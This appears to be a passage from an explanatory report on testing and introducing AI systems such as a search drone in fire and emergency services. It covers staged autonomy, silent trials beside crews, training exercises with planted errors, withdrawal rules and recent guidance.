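| Explicability | The drone follows the search order the crew has practised and announces any change before making it. | Testers pause an exercise 20 times. The crew correctly says where the drone will go next at least 18 times. |
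| Accountability | A named officer answers for wrong reports to a review panel that can ground the drone. Records show what the drone sensed, what people saw and who decided. | A mock panel investigates a planted error, questions the officer and decides whether to ground the drone. |
| Repairability | The operator can correct a room's status within 5 seconds, and every display shows the correction within another 5. | Testers introduce wrong reports and measure both times, including with a weak radio link. |

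The numbers are invented, and a real brigade would base its own on how quickly its crews need to act. The brigade also needs a performance requirement, because a drone could meet the other five requirements and still miss most people. In this example, the drone must find at least 95% of the people in rooms it reports having searched.

*A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a system's ability from its assessability, meaning how well people can judge that ability. It suggests measuring explainability by whether explanations are faithful and whether people understand them, and accountability by how complete the audit trail is. To measure resilience, testers can deliberately cause faults and time the recovery.

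One paper found that measures of assessability are less standardised than measures of ability. The paper's own model, illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner, has not yet been tested empirically. The model's measure of accountability is also too narrow for the fire brigade, whose accountability requirement includes an officer and a panel as well as records.

### A ladder of autonomy

A system that passes some of these tests may still not be ready to act alone. Angelidis and colleagues propose a five-rung ladder for AI agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis, with each rung named after the role left to the human. The last column of the table applies the ladder to the brigade's drone.

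| Human's role | What the mapping agent may do | Evidence required | Drone equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Find images and answer simple questions | It reports when no suitable image exists | Fly where the operator directs it and show video |
| 2. Collaborator | Draft a map for an analyst to edit | Accurate maps that show their uncertainty | Mark possible people for the operator to check |
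| 3. Consultant | Carry out several steps, with checkpoints | Repeated correct results on past disasters, and useful refusals to answer | Search a floor, then wait for instructions |
| 4. Approver | Prepare a finished map for approval | Agreement with analysts during live events, and claims that others can reproduce | Prepare a list of searched rooms for approval |
| 5. Observer | Act without approval on low-risk tasks | Few rejections in supervised use, then continuous monitoring | Steer around furniture |

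The agent gains responsibility in stages and moves back a stage if it fails. It starts with benchmark tasks, then repeats the work of past emergencies. Public archives contain dated requests, the images available at the time and the maps analysts delivered, so a service can test an agent on a real disaster without risk. However, an analyst's map may also contain errors, so agreement with it does not prove that the agent is right. Next, the agent runs during live events without anyone using its output. Its output then goes through the normal quality checks before the agent may do any low-risk task alone.

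Angelidis and colleagues find enough evidence for only the lowest two rungs, and it supports those only partly. In one benchmark, GPT-4o chose the right tool in 67.7% of steps but correctly answered only 9.8% of questions about ordinary aerial and satellite images. On a set of disaster tasks, the best agent shown trailed an expert's reference method by 7 percentage points on tasks of two or three steps and by 56 points on tasks of eleven or more.

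Newer models may score higher on benchmarks, but better scores alone would not justify a higher rung on the ladder, because Angelidis and colleagues know of no published study in which such an agent replayed archived emergencies or ran silently beside analysts. The ladder is only a proposal, and each service would set its own pass marks.

Angelidis and colleagues reject the view that a lower standard is acceptable because a human checks the result. They argue that people can only check what they see, and that approving the result of a long process without its evidence becomes a formality. For example, a commander who receives a list of searched rooms cannot tell which ones the drone saw poorly unless the list shows this.

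Different outputs of the same system may also need different rungs. A crew wastes a minute if the drone mistakes a hot radiator for a person, but someone may die if it reports an occupied room as empty. The brigade could therefore let the drone mark possible people long before it lets crews skip rooms that the drone reports as empty.

### What to automate and when

The ladder is useful for deciding how much autonomy one system should have, but automating one task also affects the people who do the next. *What to Automate, When, and Why* (Dert, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), presented at ISCRAM, a conference on information systems for crisis response, models this effect. It simulates people and AI systems as a network of agents that repeatedly sense what is happening, analyse it, share the results and make decisions. The level of automation affects how fast and reliable this cycle is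 and how much the agents trust one another.

Suppose a drone films 12 rooms, one every 20 seconds, and one operator needs 40 seconds to check each room's images. The drone finishes in 4 minutes, but the operator takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds from the start of filming. A faster drone would hardly help. A second operator would cut the total to 4 minutes and 40 seconds. Software that showed the operator only images that might show people could also save time, but then nobody would check the rooms where the software found no one.

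Dert and colleagues propose using their model to explore such shifts in authority and the trade-off between performance and meaningful human control. In their proof of concept, the level of automation, the agents' trust and how far ahead the agents forecast all affected performance. A simulation's results depend on its assumptions about how people gain and lose trust, so the brigade could use one to choose which arrangements to try in an exercise, but not to approve the drone.

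### Silent running beside crews

After tests on recorded footage, the drone flies at real fires while crews search every room as usual. The people directing the search do not see the drone's reports. An evaluator compares the reports with what the crews find in their first and second searches, because crews can miss people too.

Suppose the drone enters 400 rooms over 50 fires. It reports 300 as searched and 100 as not searched. Crews find 20 people in the 400 rooms. The drone had found 15 of them, marked the rooms of 3 others as "not searched", and reported the rooms of the other 2 as empty.

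The drone reported 300 rooms as searched and gave a wrong result for 2 of them, an error rate below 1%. The rate is this low only because most of the rooms were empty. The drone found 15 of the 17 people in those rooms, or 88%, which falls short of the required 95%. The three people in rooms marked "not searched" are not counted as misses here, because the drone correctly left those rooms for the crew to search.

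Silent running needs an exception to protect life. If the drone reports a person in a room that the crew has declared empty, the evaluator has to tell the commander immediately. The brigade would record this as an interruption and keep the drone's original report for the comparison.

Even a perfect result would not show that the drone helps crews. In Copenhagen, accurate alerts brought dispatchers no clear benefit. The brigade can find out how people respond to the drone only by letting them use it.

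### Exercises with planted errors

An exercise lets a crew act on wrong reports from a drone without endangering anyone. The organisers might freeze the video, shift every room number by one, or report a room as searched when they have hidden a dummy in the wardrobe. Most reports should still be correct, or the crew would learn to ignore the drone.

People need this practice more as a system takes over more of their work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes research showing that more automation improves results when all goes well, but makes people more dependent on it and can make failures worse. People may also lose the manual skills they need when the system fails. The brigade should therefore run some exercises without the drone.

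Experiencing a system's errors in training seems to make people check its advice more thoroughly than being warned about them does. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to use software that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Some students saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the software could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, though still too little. This is indirect evidence for fire crews, who have less time to check and are in physical danger.

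To see whether training has taught a crew which reports to doubt, the brigade needs to count the crew's responses to correct reports as well as wrong ones. Suppose each exercise contains 80 correct reports and 20 wrong ones.

| Crew | Wrong reports questioned | Correct reports questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| After course A | 16 of 20 | 12 of 80 |
| After course B | 16 of 20 | 60 of 80 |

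Courses A and B raise the number of errors that crews catch by the same amount. Crews who take course A can tell most wrong reports from correct ones, but those who take course B doubt almost every report, which would slow a search and make the drone nearly useless.

Crews may also learn to spot only the kinds of error they have practised. To test for this, the brigade can keep one kind of error out of the training and use it in the final exercise. It can also place some errors in routine drills, because crews who know they are being tested will probably check more than they would at a fire. A safety officer must know about each planted error and be able to stop the drill.

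The radio link should fail in some exercises too. *A Novel Approach in Multiagency and Collaborative Response* (Ziemian, Filippas and colleagues, 2026) reports on field deployments of SYNERGISE, a set of linked technologies for disaster teams. Coordination and safety appeared to improve, but the technologies depended heavily on resilient communications, training and good filtering of information.

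### Limited live use and withdrawal

If the developers fix the drone's weaknesses and the new version passes silent running and the exercises, the brigade can introduce it at two stations for six months, only in the types of building where it has succeeded. Crews may search a room sooner if the drone reports a person there, but they must still search the rooms where it reports no one. A crew would therefore still find someone the drone missed, although perhaps later than without the drone.

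The brigade should decide in advance when to withdraw it. Real fires may involve too few trapped people to reveal a decline quickly, so the brigade tests the drone every month on 20 heated dummies. A drone that still finds 95% of them will sometimes miss several by chance, while one that now finds only 80% will sometimes do well. The binomial distribution gives the chance that each rule would ground the drone in a given month:

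| Rule | Drone still finds 95% | Drone now finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Ground it after 3 or more misses | 8% | 79% |
| Ground it after 4 or more misses | 2% | 59% |

The stricter rule would ground a good drone about once a year. This would do little harm while crews can still search without the drone, so the brigade should prefer the stricter rule. If crews had come to depend on the drone, grounding it would be more dangerous, and managers would have a reason to overlook poor results.

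A brigade can withdraw one function of a system and keep the others. If a crew finds someone in a room that the drone reported as empty, the brigade can immediately stop using the drone's "nobody seen" reports but still let it mark possible people. The review panel then decides which tests the drone must pass before the brigade uses those reports again. A new software version should also go through the recorded tests and a period of silent running, because the old version's results may not apply to it.

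### When requirements conflict

Some requirements conflict, so the brigade cannot maximise all of them. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a driverless car in a crowded market square. The safest choice is to wait until the way is clear, but the car may then never get through. Similarly, a drone that avoids smoke would make few mistakes there, but it would rarely find anyone.

*Enhancing Situation and Information Management for Crisis Response* (Forens, Wielgosch and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on crisis information and identifies similar tensions. One is between full access to information and sending each person only what they need. Another is between autonomous action and a chain of command. The paper treats each as a range within which a team has to find a balance that suits the situation.

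**Detailed displays and workload.** Suppose a more detailed display helps operators catch 15 of 20 planted errors instead of 12, but adds 20 seconds per room, which delays the search of a 12-room building by 4 minutes. The brigade could show the extra detail only for rooms where the drone reports a person or has a poor view, then repeat the exercise to see whether operators still catch 15. The commander may need to see only the people found and the rooms not searched.

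A crew in thick smoke benefits from knowing where its drone will go next, but the practised search order may take the drone past a stairwell where someone is calling for help. The brigade could let the drone change the order to reach a possible survivor or save more than 30 seconds, as long as it announces the change. If crews lose track of the drone in exercises, the brigade can raise the 30-second threshold.

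**Human approval and delay.** If an operator takes 15 seconds to approve a drone's entry into each of 24 rooms, the approvals add 6 minutes. If the operator instead approves each floor of eight rooms at once, the three approvals add 45 seconds. The drone should still wait for approval before doing anything irreversible, such as breaking a window, which could let in air that feeds the fire.

Exercises can measure these delays and errors, but they cannot settle how many minutes of delay are acceptable to catch one more error. A senior officer has to decide that and answer for the decision. Firefighters and dispatchers should help decide, since the Rotterdam sessions showed that they notice effects on their work that a list of technical requirements could easily omit.

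### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Recent guidance mostly recommends that services introduce AI cautiously and keep people in charge. *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025), from NASEMSO, the association of US state officials responsible for emergency medical services, describes adoption as at an early stage. It advises caution, particularly when ambulance services use AI to document and analyse patient care.

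Holcomb's *SAFECOM and National Council of Statewide Interoperability Coordinators (NCSWIC) develop Artificial Intelligence* presents AI as a decision-support tool for American emergency call centres. He writes that centres need to evaluate it significantly before use, including its security and how well it works with other systems. These are sensible things to test, but "significantly" doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

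Ramos, the Californian police chief, recommends introducing AI in phases and expects that dispatchers could become supervisors of advanced systems. He draws on panels of police professionals and residents who met in May 2025, but reports no trial of a phased introduction. The research on dependence and lost skills suggests that these supervisors would need regular practice at taking calls themselves.

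European advice puts more emphasis on shared testing. According to *New EU report* (2025), a summary from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the policy options in the SAPEA review include common benchmarks and "sandboxes", controlled environments for testing AI before wide deployment. The academies behind the review also say AI should not replace human control. A sandbox could let several fire brigades test the same drone and pool their results, though it would not reproduce the stress of a real fire.

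British fire services have less specific guidance. In June 2026 the Fire Standards Board (2026), which sets standards for fire and rescue services in England, named AI only as an emerging topic that a new standard might cover. Services can write their own rules in the meantime. Humberside Fire and Rescue Service's *Freedom of Information* response states that the service has a formal AI policy and a steering group, and that AI makes no decisions alone. The service uses chatbots to help staff find internal documents. Errors in this task are usually easier to correct than errors during a rescue.

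This guidance is weakest where it relies on human control, because people may seldom overrule a system even when they can, as in Verhagen's simulated fires. A service that leaves the final decision to staff should therefore test them with planted errors, and publish how many errors they caught and how many correct reports they rejected.
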